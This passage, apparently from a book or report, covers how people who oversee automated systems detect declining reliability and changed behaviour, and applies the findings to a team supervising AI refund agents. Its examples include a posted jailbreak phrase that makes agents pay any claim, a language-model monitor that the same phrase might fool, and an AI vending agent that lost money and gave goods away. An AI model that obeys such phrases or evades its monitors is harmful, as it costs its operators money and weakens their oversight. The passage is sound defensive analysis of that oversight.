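The students adjusted to their system, but not enough. They overreacted most to blue balls in noisy, stable systems and underreacted most in precise, unstable ones, and 43 of 48 comparisons between systems went in the direction expected from system neglect. They earned $11.05 on average. They would have earned $8 by answering 50 percent every time and $12.95 by calculating perfectly, so they achieved about three-fifths of the possible gain.

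Practice helped little, even though the computer showed students after every round exactly when the switch had occurred. In the last four rounds, 40 of the 48 comparisons still showed the pattern. Earnings tended to rise for 131 of the 240 students, or 55 percent, which could be chance. Students clearly improved only with some of the systems that had the most precise signals.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple rule that fits most of the students fairly well. A student following the rule raises the estimate by a fixed amount after each blue ball and adjusts it by another fixed amount after each red one. The rise that best matches the correct probabilities is about 5 percentage points in the noisiest, most stable system and 58 in the most precise, least stable one. Where signals are precise, the adjustments that would have worked best in one round also work well in the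 next, so a student can learn from the feedback. In a noisier system, the best adjustments for one round may lose money in another, so feedback from a single round can mislead the student.

A modest decline in an AI agent produces noisy signals of this kind. If the refund agents slip from 90 to 85 percent correct, a wrong decision becomes 1.5 times as likely, so it is as strong a piece of evidence as a blue ball from the noisiest bins. A team that starts out 5 percent sure of a decline should be only about 11 percent sure after finding two wrong decisions in a row. System neglect suggests the team will be much more alarmed than that.

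The opposite mistake is more likely when a coding agent suddenly fails a test it has always passed, the day after its supplier replaced the model. That signal is precise and the system is unstable, so the team should act at once but may wait for more evidence. Both predictions extend an experiment with coloured balls to AI agents. Unlike supervisors, the students in that experiment also knew the chance of a switch. A team can estimate this chance roughly by logging updates and how many of them changed the agents' behaviour.

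### Judging that an automated aid has become worse

The third task combines the difficulties of the other two because the supervisor has to learn the system's normal reliability and then decide whether it has fallen. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), Furuya, Battistel and colleagues had 20 students watch a robot arm in virtual reality as it sorted coloured objects into two bins. The arm sorted 25, 50 or 75 percent of them correctly. Students pressed a button when they felt sure of this rate, which then rose, fell or stayed the same. They watched until they felt confident again, then reported what had happened.

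These changes were very large by the standards of working machinery, and the students knew when a change might occur. They were right 67 percent of the time when reliability had moved by 50 points and 48 percent when it had moved by 25. When nothing had changed, they were right only 36 percent of the time, barely better than guessing among the three answers.

The students usually decided after watching the arm sort only five to seven objects. Furuya and colleagues compared them with a simple rule that reports an increase in reliability after at least four successes in six. When reliability rises from 50 to 75 percent, the rule is right 83 percent of the time, while the students were right 50 percent of the time. But the rule also reports an increase 34 percent of the time when reliability has stayed at 50 percent, so the comparison makes it look better than it is. Six observations are too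 few for any method to judge the change accurately. Students who watched for longer were right more often.

Conventional automation provides evidence closer to a supervisor's job. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first inspected 60 to 100 screens to learn the aid's reliability, which was either 75 or 90 percent. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, without any announcement. Participants checked each of the aid's answers and pressed a button marked "Failure" if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

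Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to the reports:

probability of a report = 1 / (1 + e^−(A + B × loss))

Here loss is the fall in reliability in percentage points, and A and B depend on the starting reliability and the number of screens seen. After 100 screens with a 90 percent aid, A is −2.359 and B is 0.514. With no loss, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^2.359), or about 9 percent, which is the rate of false reports. The fitted values give these rates for a typical participant:

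| Screens seen | Starting reliability | Reports with no loss | With a 5-point loss | With a 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 60 | 75% | 14% | 40% | 73% |
| 60 | 90% | 4% | 28% | 79% |
| 100 | 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 100 | 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

After 20 screens, people missed most failures of either size. After 100, a loss of 2.5 points gave a 50 percent chance of a report with the 75 percent aid, while the 90 percent aid required a loss of 4.6 points. People were slower to report failures of the better aid, but they also made far fewer false reports. They may have demanded more evidence before reporting, so the difference does not show that they watched the better aid less carefully.

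Participants varied greatly in how much evidence they wanted before pressing the button. According to the fitted model, with the 90 percent aid, a person one standard deviation readier to press it than the typical participant would raise a false report in 39 percent of the scenarios without a loss and catch 89 percent of the 5-point losses. A person one standard deviation more cautious than typical would raise a false report in 1 percent of those scenarios and catch 16 percent of those losses. Averaged over everyone, the false report rate is roughly 17 percent with the 90 percent aid and 37 percent with the 75 percent aid, both higher than the typical participant's rates.

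### What a perfect count could achieve

The amount of information in 100 screens limits how many 5-point losses even an attentive person can detect, so a participant who misses 45 percent of them may not be doing badly.

An aid that is 90 percent reliable makes 10 errors in 100 screens on average, and one that has slipped to 85 percent makes 15, but both counts vary by chance. Suppose each screen carries an independent chance of error, and an observer counts every error and reports a decline if there are 15 or more. This observer will make a false report 7 percent of the time and catch 54 percent of the declines. With a limit of 14 errors, the figures are 12 and 65 percent. The typical participant makes a false report about 9 percent of the time. An observer who matches that rate by using a limit of 14 on some occasions and 15 on the rest will catch about 57 percent of the declines.

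| Fall in reliability | False reports, both | Caught by people | Caught by a perfect count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 9% | 55% | 57% |
| 90% to 80% | 9% | 94% | 93% |
| 75% to 70% | 31% | 68% | 73% |
| 75% to 65% | 31% | 91% | 95% |

On these figures, people miss drops in reliability almost entirely because they check too few cases. Out of 100 drops from 90 to 85 percent, people miss 45, and a perfect count of the same cases would miss 43. Training people to concentrate harder would therefore improve detection very little, while checking more cases would improve it a lot.

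The tie is closer than I would expect.

People rarely do as well as a perfect count, and this count also knew the exact starting reliability, which participants had to learn. The errors in the experiment may have been spread more evenly than chance would spread them, in which case a count could have caught more. The estimate for people is also uncertain. Given the margins of error that Tan and colleagues report, the true figure for the 5-point loss could be between about 42 and 68 percent. Still, the comparison shows that we can't blame inattention for most of the misses without first checking how much the data could have shown.

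To detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 percent nine times in ten, with a false alarm one time in twenty, a team must check about 360 decisions. Detecting a fall from 99 to 98 percent equally reliably takes about 1,200, even though the number of errors doubles. A serious relative decline can therefore go unnoticed for longer when the agents are more accurate to begin with.

A real supervisor also faces declines much less often than these participants did. Two-thirds of the scenarios in the experiment included a loss of reliability. Suppose a refund desk checks decisions in stretches of 100, and reliability falls from 90 to 85 percent in only one stretch out of 20. A supervisor with the typical participant's detection and false-alarm rates would make about three correct reports and eight false ones over 100 stretches. Colleagues would find nothing wrong about three times out of four, and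 would soon stop taking the reports seriously.

The refund team's task is also harder than the inspectors' because its feedback is delayed. The inspectors could check every answer on the spot, but even a perfect count of the bank's late notices would only show how the agents were performing six weeks ago.

### Beliefs that lag behind the machine

People who work with an aid every day hold some belief about its reliability even if nobody asks them to report failures, and that belief tends to lag behind the aid's actual reliability. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), participants classified ships using automated advice whose reliability rose and fell without warning. At the start, their estimates of its reliability did not match the true level. A period of poor advice also lowered their later estimates, even after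 the aid had recovered.

Psychologists often describe such learning with a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a is the learning rate. Suppose a person correctly believes that an aid is 90 percent reliable, and its reliability then falls to 85 percent. With a at 0.05, the estimate moves halfway to the new value after about 14 cases, on average. But a single error lowers it by 4.5 points, almost as much as the real decline, so the estimate fluctuates constantly. With a at 0.01, a single error lowers it by less than a point, but moving halfway takes about 69 cases. When errors are rare, no learning rate makes the estimate both quick and steady, and the perfect count has the same limit.

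The rule does not explain every lag, because it treats evidence of good and bad performance alike, whereas the people classifying ships were slow to trust the aid again after it had performed badly. A refund team might likewise keep checking every claim long after the fault behind an incident is fixed, which would leave less time to look for new faults. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that poor advice made people's use of the aid diverge from their estimates of its reliability. A manager therefore can't infer what staff believe about the agents from how often staff overrule them.

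### A cumulative-sum chart

Factory inspectors have long had to detect small shifts in noisy processes, such as a machine starting to turn out more faulty parts. One standard statistical tool for this is the cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small excesses that would not look alarming on their own.

Suppose the refund agents normally get 90 percent of decisions right, and a member of staff checks 20 of the previous day's decisions. The checker should find two wrong decisions a day on average, or three if reliability has fallen to 85 percent. The team takes the midpoint, 2.5, as its reference and keeps a running total:

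today's total = max(0, yesterday's total + wrong decisions found today − 2.5)

While the agents are healthy, the total usually falls back to zero. After a decline it tends to climb, and the team investigates when it passes 5. In this example, reliability falls to 85 percent on day 6:

| Day | Wrong decisions found | Minus 2.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
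| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 4 | +1.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | +0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | +2.5 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 2 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | +0.5 | 4.5 |
| 13 | 4 | +1.5 | 6 (investigate) |

No single day looks alarming. Even day 10 has only five wrong decisions, and healthy agents would have a day at least that bad about once a month. The chart signals on day 13 because it adds up the small excesses from earlier days. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good days doesn't hide a later decline.

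If errors occur at random, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 100 working days. On average, it detects a fall to 85 percent after about ten working days and a fall to 80 percent after about four. Raising the limit above 5 would make false alarms rarer but detection slower. The chart has no more information than an attentive person who counts errors, and ten days of checking still means checking 200 decisions. But it applies a fixed standard of evidence, whereas the inspectors' standards differed enormously, and it keeps a record that doesn't fade over a weekend as memory can.

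Gradual losses of reliability take longer to detect. If the share of wrong decisions starts at 10 percent and rises by a tenth of a point a week, the chart will probably trigger an alarm within about five months, before the share is much above 12 percent. A manager who only compares each week with the last may never notice the rise, because the number of errors in 100 checked decisions typically varies by about three through chance alone.

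An average can also hide a decline in one kind of case. If one claim in ten is in a foreign language and the agents' reliability on those claims falls from 90 to 80 percent, overall reliability drops by only one percentage point. Separate charts for ten kinds of claim would show the decline sooner, but at 20 daily checks each they would require 200 checks a day and produce a false alarm about every ten working days. The team may prefer separate charts only for the claims where mistakes do the most harm.

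The chart also depends on someone knowing which decisions were wrong. If the checkers become more lenient, the total will stay low while the agents get worse. The total will also rise if customers start sending harder claims, even though the agents have not changed. An alarm is therefore a reason to look for the cause, and rerunning a fixed set of old claims can help show whether the agents or the claims have changed.

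A team that recalculates its baseline for normal performance each month from the month before will come to accept a slow decline as normal, much as the viewers of the couch did. It should set the baseline from a period when it had checked the agents thoroughly, and change it only deliberately, recording the date and reason.

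## Controlling a system whose behaviour changes

A chart of wrong decisions can show that the refund agents have become less reliable, but not whether they still respond to a correction as they did last month. In a nonstationary system, the rule linking actions to results changes while someone is controlling it. The output may look normal until someone intervenes, so the first sign of the change can be a correction that goes wrong.

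### When a good correction stops working

Suppose the team wants the agents to pass 50 requests a day to human approvers, and adjusts how cautious the agents are whenever the number drifts. One step of caution has always changed the number by 10 a day. Then the supplier updates the language model, and one step changes the number by 25. The agents are passing on 60 requests, 10 too many, and the team tries to remove the whole gap with each correction:

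gap with the old model: +10, 0, 0, 0

gap with the new model: +10, −15, +22.5, −33.75

With the new model, the team's first step removes 25 requests instead of 10 and leaves the approvers with 15 too few. The team reverses by a step and a half, which adds 37.5, and the swings keep growing:

next gap = gap × (1 − actual effect of a step ÷ assumed effect)

In this example, that is the gap times −1.5. Full corrections widen the gap whenever the actual effect is more than twice the assumed one. This happens even though the example has no delay and no supply line to forget, because the team is repeating a method that was exactly right until the update.

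### The stages of adapting

Engineers have studied this problem since the 1960s, mainly because damage or a failed stabiliser can change how an aircraft responds to its pilot. In a typical experiment, the participant uses a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target, and the experimenter changes how the cursor responds. At first the stick's tilt sets the cursor's speed, so the cursor stops when the stick returns to the centre. After the change, the tilt sets the cursor's acceleration, so the cursor keeps moving until the participant pushes the stick the other way to stop it.

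Van Ham (2021), in *Adaptive Manual Control*, describes three stages of adaptation that Young and colleagues proposed in 1964. The person detects that something has changed, identifies how the system now responds, and modifies their own control to suit it. A later model by Phatak and Bekey adds a stage before these, in which the person still controls the new system as if it were the old one, and a stage after them, in which control is steady and the person can refine the new strategy. In the early experiments, the whole adaptation took two to five seconds.

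At the refund desk, the same stages could take weeks, and each can fail separately. A team that detects the swings but wrongly blames customers will not think of taking smaller steps and might even make larger corrections. Jakimovska, Pool and colleagues (2023) tested one model of the modification stage, in which people change their response in proportion to the size of the unusual errors. That works only if the new system needs a bigger response.

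Barragan (2023), in *Modeling the Human Operator's Detection of a Change in Controlled Element Dynamics*, simulated a person who never adapts. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. When the stick changed from setting speed to setting acceleration, the margin fell from 52.8 to −24.6 degrees, and a negative margin means that the swings grow. After the opposite change, the margin was 143 degrees and the loop stayed stable, but the simulated person followed the target much less well than one who adapted.

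### Testing the rule of unusual error

In 1969 Phatak and Bekey proposed that people learn how large their errors normally are and how fast those errors change, and notice a new situation when either passes a limit. Van Ham, Pool and Mulder (2022) tested this rule at Delft University of Technology in *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error and Error Rate*. Six trained students completed 96 runs, each with a sudden change from speed control to acceleration control, and pressed a button when they noticed it. Half of their responses came within 6.6 seconds of the change.

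| | Too early | 2.2–7.4 seconds after the change | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6% | 50% | 43% | 1% |
| Phatak and Bekey's limits | 0% | 0% | 7% | 93% |
| Limits at 3.9 standard deviations | 9% | 47% | 32% | 12% |

The original limits were far too wide. Limits at 3.9 times the normal variation matched the participants' behaviour much more closely, but van Ham and colleagues chose that number to fit these same runs, so it may not hold for other systems.

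Slower changes take longer to notice. In *Online Identification and Detection of Manual Control Adaptation with Recursive Time Series* (Plaetinck, Pool and colleagues, 2025), eight people tracked a target while the system they were controlling changed either almost at once or over about 15 seconds. They correctly reported 88 percent of the changes. The median delay, measured from the midpoint of the change, was 5.2 seconds for sudden changes and 11.4 seconds for gradual ones. By the time people reported a gradual change, it was nearly always at least 95 percent complete.

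These participants knew to look for a change, and three-quarters of the runs contained one. They also reported a change in 15 of the 47 runs that had none, although six of those reports came from one participant who had not realised that pressing the button was optional. Plaetinck and colleagues point out that a pilot in normal operation would not be expecting a change.

A rule based on unusual error also explains only some detections. Barragan tested 15 people on changes from speed to acceleration and the reverse, and fitted detection rules to a set of runs, half of which contained no change. For the change from speed to acceleration, a limit on the error gave the right answer in 89 percent of runs. For the opposite change, no limit did better than 50 percent, the same as never reporting a change. Yet people noticed both changes about equally fast, with median delays of 1.73 and 1.83 seconds.

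They must have been using something other than the size of the error. A limit on the cursor's acceleration classified 99 percent of the runs correctly, but it often reacted within a few hundredths of a second, much faster than any person could. *Predicting Human Operators' Detection of Time-Varying Changes in Controlled Element Dynamics* (Barragan, Pool and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, identifies the relationship between the control input and the system's response as crucial. On this account, people expect a certain response to each movement of the stick and notice when they get a different one.

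*Predicting Human Detection of Changes in Controlled Element Dynamics in Manual Control* (Eppenga, Pool and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that works this way. In simulated tracking, the model detected nearly every change, with a false-positive rate of about 2 percent, and its average detection times matched those of real people. But the simulations covered only the change from controlling speed to controlling acceleration, and the size of the error already explains fairly well how people detect that change.

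The refund team could also face the less visible kind of change. If one step of caution began to change referrals by only 4 instead of 10, repeated corrections would still shrink the gap from 10 to 6, 3.6 and 2.2, so the chart would look normal. A team that had recorded an expected fall of 10 would see a fall of 4 and have a reason to ask why. It would need to compare averages over a week or two, because chance typically moves a daily count of about 50 by about seven.

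### Steering compared with watching

If people detect a change by comparing what they did with what happened, those who only watch should be worse at detecting it. Two early experiments gave conflicting results. Young found that people who were watching took two to five times as long to notice a change as people who were steering. Ephrath, using a simulated landing, found that the watchers noticed changes faster and missed fewer of them.

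In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) compared the two roles again, using five student pilots. Each student sometimes steered the cursor and sometimes watched an autopilot tuned to roughly match that student's accuracy. Control inputs at first set mostly the cursor's speed, then suddenly began to set almost only its acceleration, and the students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If a student didn't respond within six seconds, the system returned to normal and the researchers counted a miss. In some trials, the students also used their other hand to keep a second, unstable cursor centred.

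All five students were faster when they steered. They also caught fewer of the changes, as the averages of their individual results show:

| | Steering | Watching |
|---|---|---|
| Changes caught, no second task | 48% | 69% |
| Changes caught, with second task | 38% | 58% |
| False alarms per six-second interval, no second task | 12% | 14% |
| False alarms per six-second interval, with second task | 12% | 15% |

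Wickens and Kessel describe steering as only slightly less accurate than watching. Their accuracy measure also accounts for false alarms, and the advantage of watching was consistent for only three of the five students. Still, the students caught about 20 percentage points more of the changes when watching, which is a large gap, and it would be wrong to cite this experiment as evidence that people at the controls detect more changes.

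Their explanation accounts for both results. A person who is steering knows how they moved the stick and can feel their hand moving differently to compensate for a change. The students' hand movements sped up soon after a change, and detections while steering accumulated quickly in the first second or two and then slowed. Detections while watching showed no such slowdown. But successful compensation also shrinks the error on the screen, so a student who didn't notice the early change in their hand movements had less to see afterwards. Wickens and Kessel mention an earlier report of people who adapted so well that they never noticed the change.

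The same reasoning may resolve the earlier disagreement. In Ephrath's experiment, the failure gradually pushed the aircraft off its path but did not change how it responded to the controls, so the pilots could feel nothing new through them. Contact with the controls seems to help when the way a system responds to them changes, and much less when only the level of an output changes.

The same students did both tasks, so when they watched, they could use what they had learned from steering. Wickens and Kessel suspected that people who had only ever watched would do worse, and many supervisors of AI agents may be in that position.

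### When practice makes people less flexible

Experience with a system can also make people stick to one way of running it. Cañas and colleagues studied this in 2003 with a simulated fire-fighting task. According to *Cognitive inflexibility and the development and use of strategies* (2005), people sometimes fail to adapt their strategy to an unexpected change, but the failure harms their performance only when the change matters to the strategy they are using.

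Suppose one player puts fires out with water and another clears strips of ground in their path. If the water drops become less effective without warning, the first player's method fails and the second player may not notice. A stronger wind could do the reverse, because the fire would reach the strips before they were finished. How well a person copes with one change is therefore a poor guide to how well they will cope with another.

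Practice is most likely to reduce flexibility when conditions never vary and the same strategy always succeeds, because the person then has little reason to learn why it works or to try anything else. Van Ham and colleagues, by contrast, let the Delft students control both versions of the system and rehearse the switch between them before the test. The students' quick detections therefore show what people can do in a favourable case, when they have already met the change.

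A refund team could easily gain the less useful kind of experience. If adding examples to the instructions has fixed every problem for a year, staff will probably add more when the next problem appears, even if a new model does worse with more examples because it copies them too literally. Practising on a test copy with two or three different models would give staff a chance to see their usual fix fail.

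### Four ways AI agents change

None of these experiments involved AI agents. The tracking tasks are closest to conventional automation, and their participants acted continuously and saw the effects immediately. Their reaction times therefore mean little for a team supervising AI agents at a refund desk. The need to compare each action with its effect should carry over, because the team also learns how its agents respond by trying to correct them.

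| What changes | Is the supervisor told? | Do fixed test cases reveal it? | Does settling claims by hand reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Often, but the notice can't say how this team's instructions will now work | Yes | Yes, if staff compare their decisions with the agents' |
| The agents' memory builds up | No | Only if the test copy has the current memory | Yes, by the same comparison |
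| The company adds a tool | Perhaps, if colleagues pass the news on | Yes, if the cases call for the tool | Yes, by the same comparison |
| Customers or other agents adapt | No | No, because the old cases stay the same | Often, because staff see the new kinds of claim |

Testers need to take particular care with an agent's memory. In the simulation where a customer-service agent came to favour refunds, a test copy with an empty memory would not have shown the shift.

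Fixed test cases should also measure how the agents respond to a correction. A test at the usual caution setting might produce 50 referrals both before and after an update, even if the effect of adjusting that setting has changed. Running the same 400 old requests again with caution one step lower would show the team that a step now removes 25 referrals instead of 10, before any live correction goes wrong. This is closer to what the steering students had than settling claims by hand, which keeps staff familiar with the customers but not with the team's own controls.

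The team's record of its own corrections may be the nearest equivalent to the feeling in the hand. If approvers quietly fix more of the agents' decisions each week, the number of complaints may stay flat while the agents get worse. A count of those fixes would reveal the problem. The Delft work offers some support for monitoring corrections as well as results. When the change was gradual, one program that analysed participants' control movements typically detected it about 4.5 seconds before they pressed the button. But the program was right in just 42 percent of those runs, so a rise in fixes is only a reason to investigate.

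Until the team has measured the effect of an update, it can make only half of each correction it thinks is needed, as a precaution. With the new model, the gap would then go from +10 to −2.5 and then +0.6 instead of growing. If the update had changed nothing, recovery would be slower than with full corrections, with the gap going from +10 to +5 and then +2.5.

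## Systems that move faster than their supervisors

Making half a correction and watching the result works only if the problem stays about the same size in the meantime. If a fault in the refund agents spreads while the team discusses it, a correction that would have been enough at the start of the meeting may be too small by the end.

A system that changes by itself is harder to control, even for people who understand it. Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, describes an experiment with a microworld about the growth of imaginary creatures. In one version nothing changed unless the participant acted, while in two others the system also changed by itself. People controlled the self-changing versions less well, although they worked out the links between the variables just as accurately.

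### Fires that spread while help is on its way

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer and his colleague Allard studied this problem with a simulated forest fire. The participant plays the fire chief, who learns of fires from a spotter plane and sends out units. The units report where they are and what they are doing. The fire keeps spreading while the chief thinks and the units travel.

Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three kinds of delay in such tasks. Dead time is the time before anything responds to an order, a time constant is the time the response needs to take effect, and an information delay is the time before the fire chief hears about it. All three look the same to the chief, who gives an order and sees no result for a while, but they call for different remedies. If the units are slow, the chief has to send them earlier. If the reports are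 late, the chief has to work out when the units have finished and are free for another fire.

Brehmer summarised the results in a paper printed in Collyer (1992), *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*. Participants allowed for the time that units spent travelling and putting out fires, which they could watch on the screen, but not for dead time or late reports, which they had to infer. Telling them that reports would be late did not help. They could also have countered the delays by letting the unit commanders, who saw the fire directly, make more of the decisions, but they did not.

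Funke describes a similar result from a temperature-control task, in which telling participants about a delay in advance did not help them. They eventually learned to control the temperature even with a long delay, but they had 1,200 rounds to practice, while a team facing a fast-moving incident has only one attempt.

### Responding early and with too much

People who cannot calculate how far a fire will spread can still put it out. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight 28 fires each. Fires that started close to the units needed only one unit, while those further away needed four because they would have spread by the time the units arrived. On average, the students sent 3.2 units to the close fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They also moved most of their units into new positions before any fire had started.

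In a second experiment, 40 other students could not move their units until a fire broke out. They initially sent no more units to distant fires than to close ones. The more successful students sent more units at once, but were no better at judging how many were needed.

The fire reached the base in 84 of the 800 games in the second experiment, but in only 2 of the 280 in the first. The ban on moving early is one plausible reason. But the second simulation also ran twice as fast, which Brehmer and Nählinder think made little difference. And it charged the students for using their units, which may have discouraged large responses.

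A refund team can likewise prepare its response by deciding what it will switch off and who may do it. But an unnecessary shutdown does much more harm than sending an unnecessary fire engine, so the team should be able to stop one kind of payment without stopping everything.

### Practice, stress and the wish to know more

Practising at full speed may be a poor way to prepare for a fast system. In *Learning Under High Cognitive Workload*, Lerch, Gonzalez and Lebiere (1999) had 33 people run a simulated water network, pumping water out of tanks before various deadlines with a limited number of pumps. One group played six eight-minute games a day for three days. The other played two 24-minute games a day for two days, then switched to the faster eight-minute games on the third.

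Both groups practised for 48 minutes a day, so the slow group played far fewer games. The two groups did about equally well on the first day, but the slow group improved more. Most of the benefit went to people who scored below average on a test of abstract reasoning. Low scorers who practised only at full speed learned little in three days. Lerch and colleagues suggest that fast play left them no attention for working out which decisions had been good. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only about eight people in each combination of speed and test score. Even so, a refund team could easily try replaying an old incident at a third of its real speed.

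Stress can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how often they fail. Funke reports an experiment by Dörner and Pfeifer in which people fought five simulated fires under time pressure, and some of the people also heard loud background noise. Both groups had similar success rates, but the group that heard the noise sent the wrong amount of help more often and tended to react to events instead of anticipating them.

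Time pressure also makes it riskier to stop and ask questions. In the 1990s José Kerstholt had people look after a simulated athlete whose fitness could suddenly decline. They could look for the cause or try a treatment straight away, and they tended to look for the cause first even when the decline was fast enough for the delay to do harm.

### What thirty minutes cost

Suppose somebody finds a phrase that makes the refund agents pay any claim, and posts it online. Once wrongful payments reach $500, the total doubles every 5 minutes. The team needs 10 minutes to notice, 15 to find the cause and 5 to change the agents' instructions.

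final loss = loss at the start × 2^(minutes until the fix works ÷ minutes per doubling)

Thirty minutes contain six doublings, so the loss grows 2^6 = 64-fold, to $32,000.

| What the team changes | Minutes until the fix works | Growth | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 64-fold | $32,000 |
| Notices in 5 minutes instead of 10 | 25 | 32-fold | $16,000 |
| Finds the cause in 5 minutes instead of 15 | 20 | 16-fold | $8,000 |
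| Acts in 1 minute instead of 5 | 26 | 37-fold | $18,400 |
| All three | 11 | 4.6-fold | $2,300 |
| Stops the agents first and finds the cause later | 15 | 8-fold | $4,000 |

Every five minutes saved halves the loss, whichever step they come from, so the team should start with the step that is easiest to shorten. This will often mean postponing the diagnosis, which takes the longest and is not needed to stop the system. If the loss grew by the same amount every minute, saving five minutes out of thirty would prevent only about a sixth of it.

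Doubling also makes the problem look small when the team first sees it. After 10 minutes the loss is $2,000, which hardly seems to justify a shutdown. Half of the eventual $32,000 is lost in the last five minutes. Real growth eventually slows, in this case once most of the people willing to cheat have read the post, but the team cannot count on that happening within half an hour.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

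On 1 August 2012, an automated system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The case is evidence about conventional automation. The best account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, which settled without admitting or denying the findings.

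Knight had installed new code for a trading programme that began that day, but a technician missed one of the system's eight servers. Orders for the programme carried a marker that was meant to activate the new code. On the missed server, it instead activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the rest. The server therefore kept trading, and 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

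From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, another Knight system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named both the trading system and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The firm had given that account a $2 million limit but had not linked it to anything that could block an order. The staff's monitoring screen did not display limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the trades had come from.

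They looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers on which it was working correctly. New orders then activated the old function on those servers as well.

This was a rollback, a return to an earlier version, which is a sensible first thing to try when software fails on the day of a change. It backfired because the fault was in the earlier version and incoming orders still carried the new marker. Staff would not have needed to know the cause to disconnect the system. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to do that.

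Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when another system used test data in live trading, and had responded mainly by fixing that system. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement and described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The case shows that early notice is of little use to people who have no agreed way to stop the system, though a single disaster cannot show how often hurried interventions backfire.

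### Four remedies and their costs

**Automatic limits** act without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. In the example, software that stopped the refund agents as soon as payments were $2,000 above normal would act after 10 minutes and prevent the other $30,000 of losses. But the software cannot distinguish fraud from a busy day. If honest claims exceed the limit in one hour out of 500, a desk that runs around the clock will stop without good reason about 18 times a year. The spending limits on ordering agents involve the same trade-off.

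**A pause before irreversible actions** gives the team time to cancel them. Suppose the software holds every payment for 30 minutes. A team that needs 30 minutes to respond could then cancel every wrongful payment made after the doubling began, and would lose at most the first $500. Honest customers would wait half an hour longer for their money, which most would hardly notice. The same pause would be much more annoying in a live conversation, and it works only for actions that can wait. Requiring a person's approval for each payment also creates a pause, but it takes up the approvers' time on ordinary days too.

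**Slower operation** can make the loss grow more slowly. If halving the agents' speed made the loss double every 10 minutes instead of every five, it would grow 8-fold during the same 30-minute response, as good a result as stopping first. Brehmer notes that people who run industrial processes sometimes run them below the best pace because they could not keep up with the interventions a faster pace would require. A refund desk that always ran at half speed would build up a backlog, but running slowly for only a few hours after each update would create a much smaller one. The slow period has to include real use. Knight installed its new code over several days, but the orders that exposed the fault all came on the first day of the new programme.

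**A faster monitor** can make decisions that people are too far away or too slow to make. Brehmer argues that delegation becomes necessary when delays are long, unless the person in charge has a model that accounts for them. His example is intensive care, where a doctor reviews the treatment plan every 24 hours, a nurse checks on the patient every six hours, and a nurse's aide watches from minute to minute. At the refund desk, a program could check each payment and suspend suspicious ones, while staff decide whether to resume them. The monitor will sometimes suspend good payments, however, and somebody has to supervise it as well.

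A monitor built from a language model might also be fooled by the phrase that fooled the agents. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. A later version used better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the second agent contributed to the improvement, but the later losses show that adding it was not enough to prevent such failures.

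### Work left half done

Any of these remedies can interrupt an agent in the middle of a task. Suppose a refund agent is stopped after it has paid a customer but before it has marked the claim as settled. When the team restarts it, the agent finds the claim still open and pays again. Software can prevent this by recording each payment under the claim's number and refusing a second one.

The team could also let each agent finish its current case before stopping. If a case takes two minutes and the loss doubles every five minutes, this adds about a third to the loss (2^(2/5) = 1.32). That may be worthwhile when half-finished cases are hard to repair, but not when the current cases are causing the harm.

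Stopping a system also does not undo what it has already done. When Knight's system stopped sending orders, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that the people overseeing them can reverse an output or stop the system in a safe state. Reversing a loan rejection is fairly simple. An agent's output may be harder to reverse, because it can be a series of payments and messages, some of them already in other companies' systems, where the supervisor's stop button has no effect.

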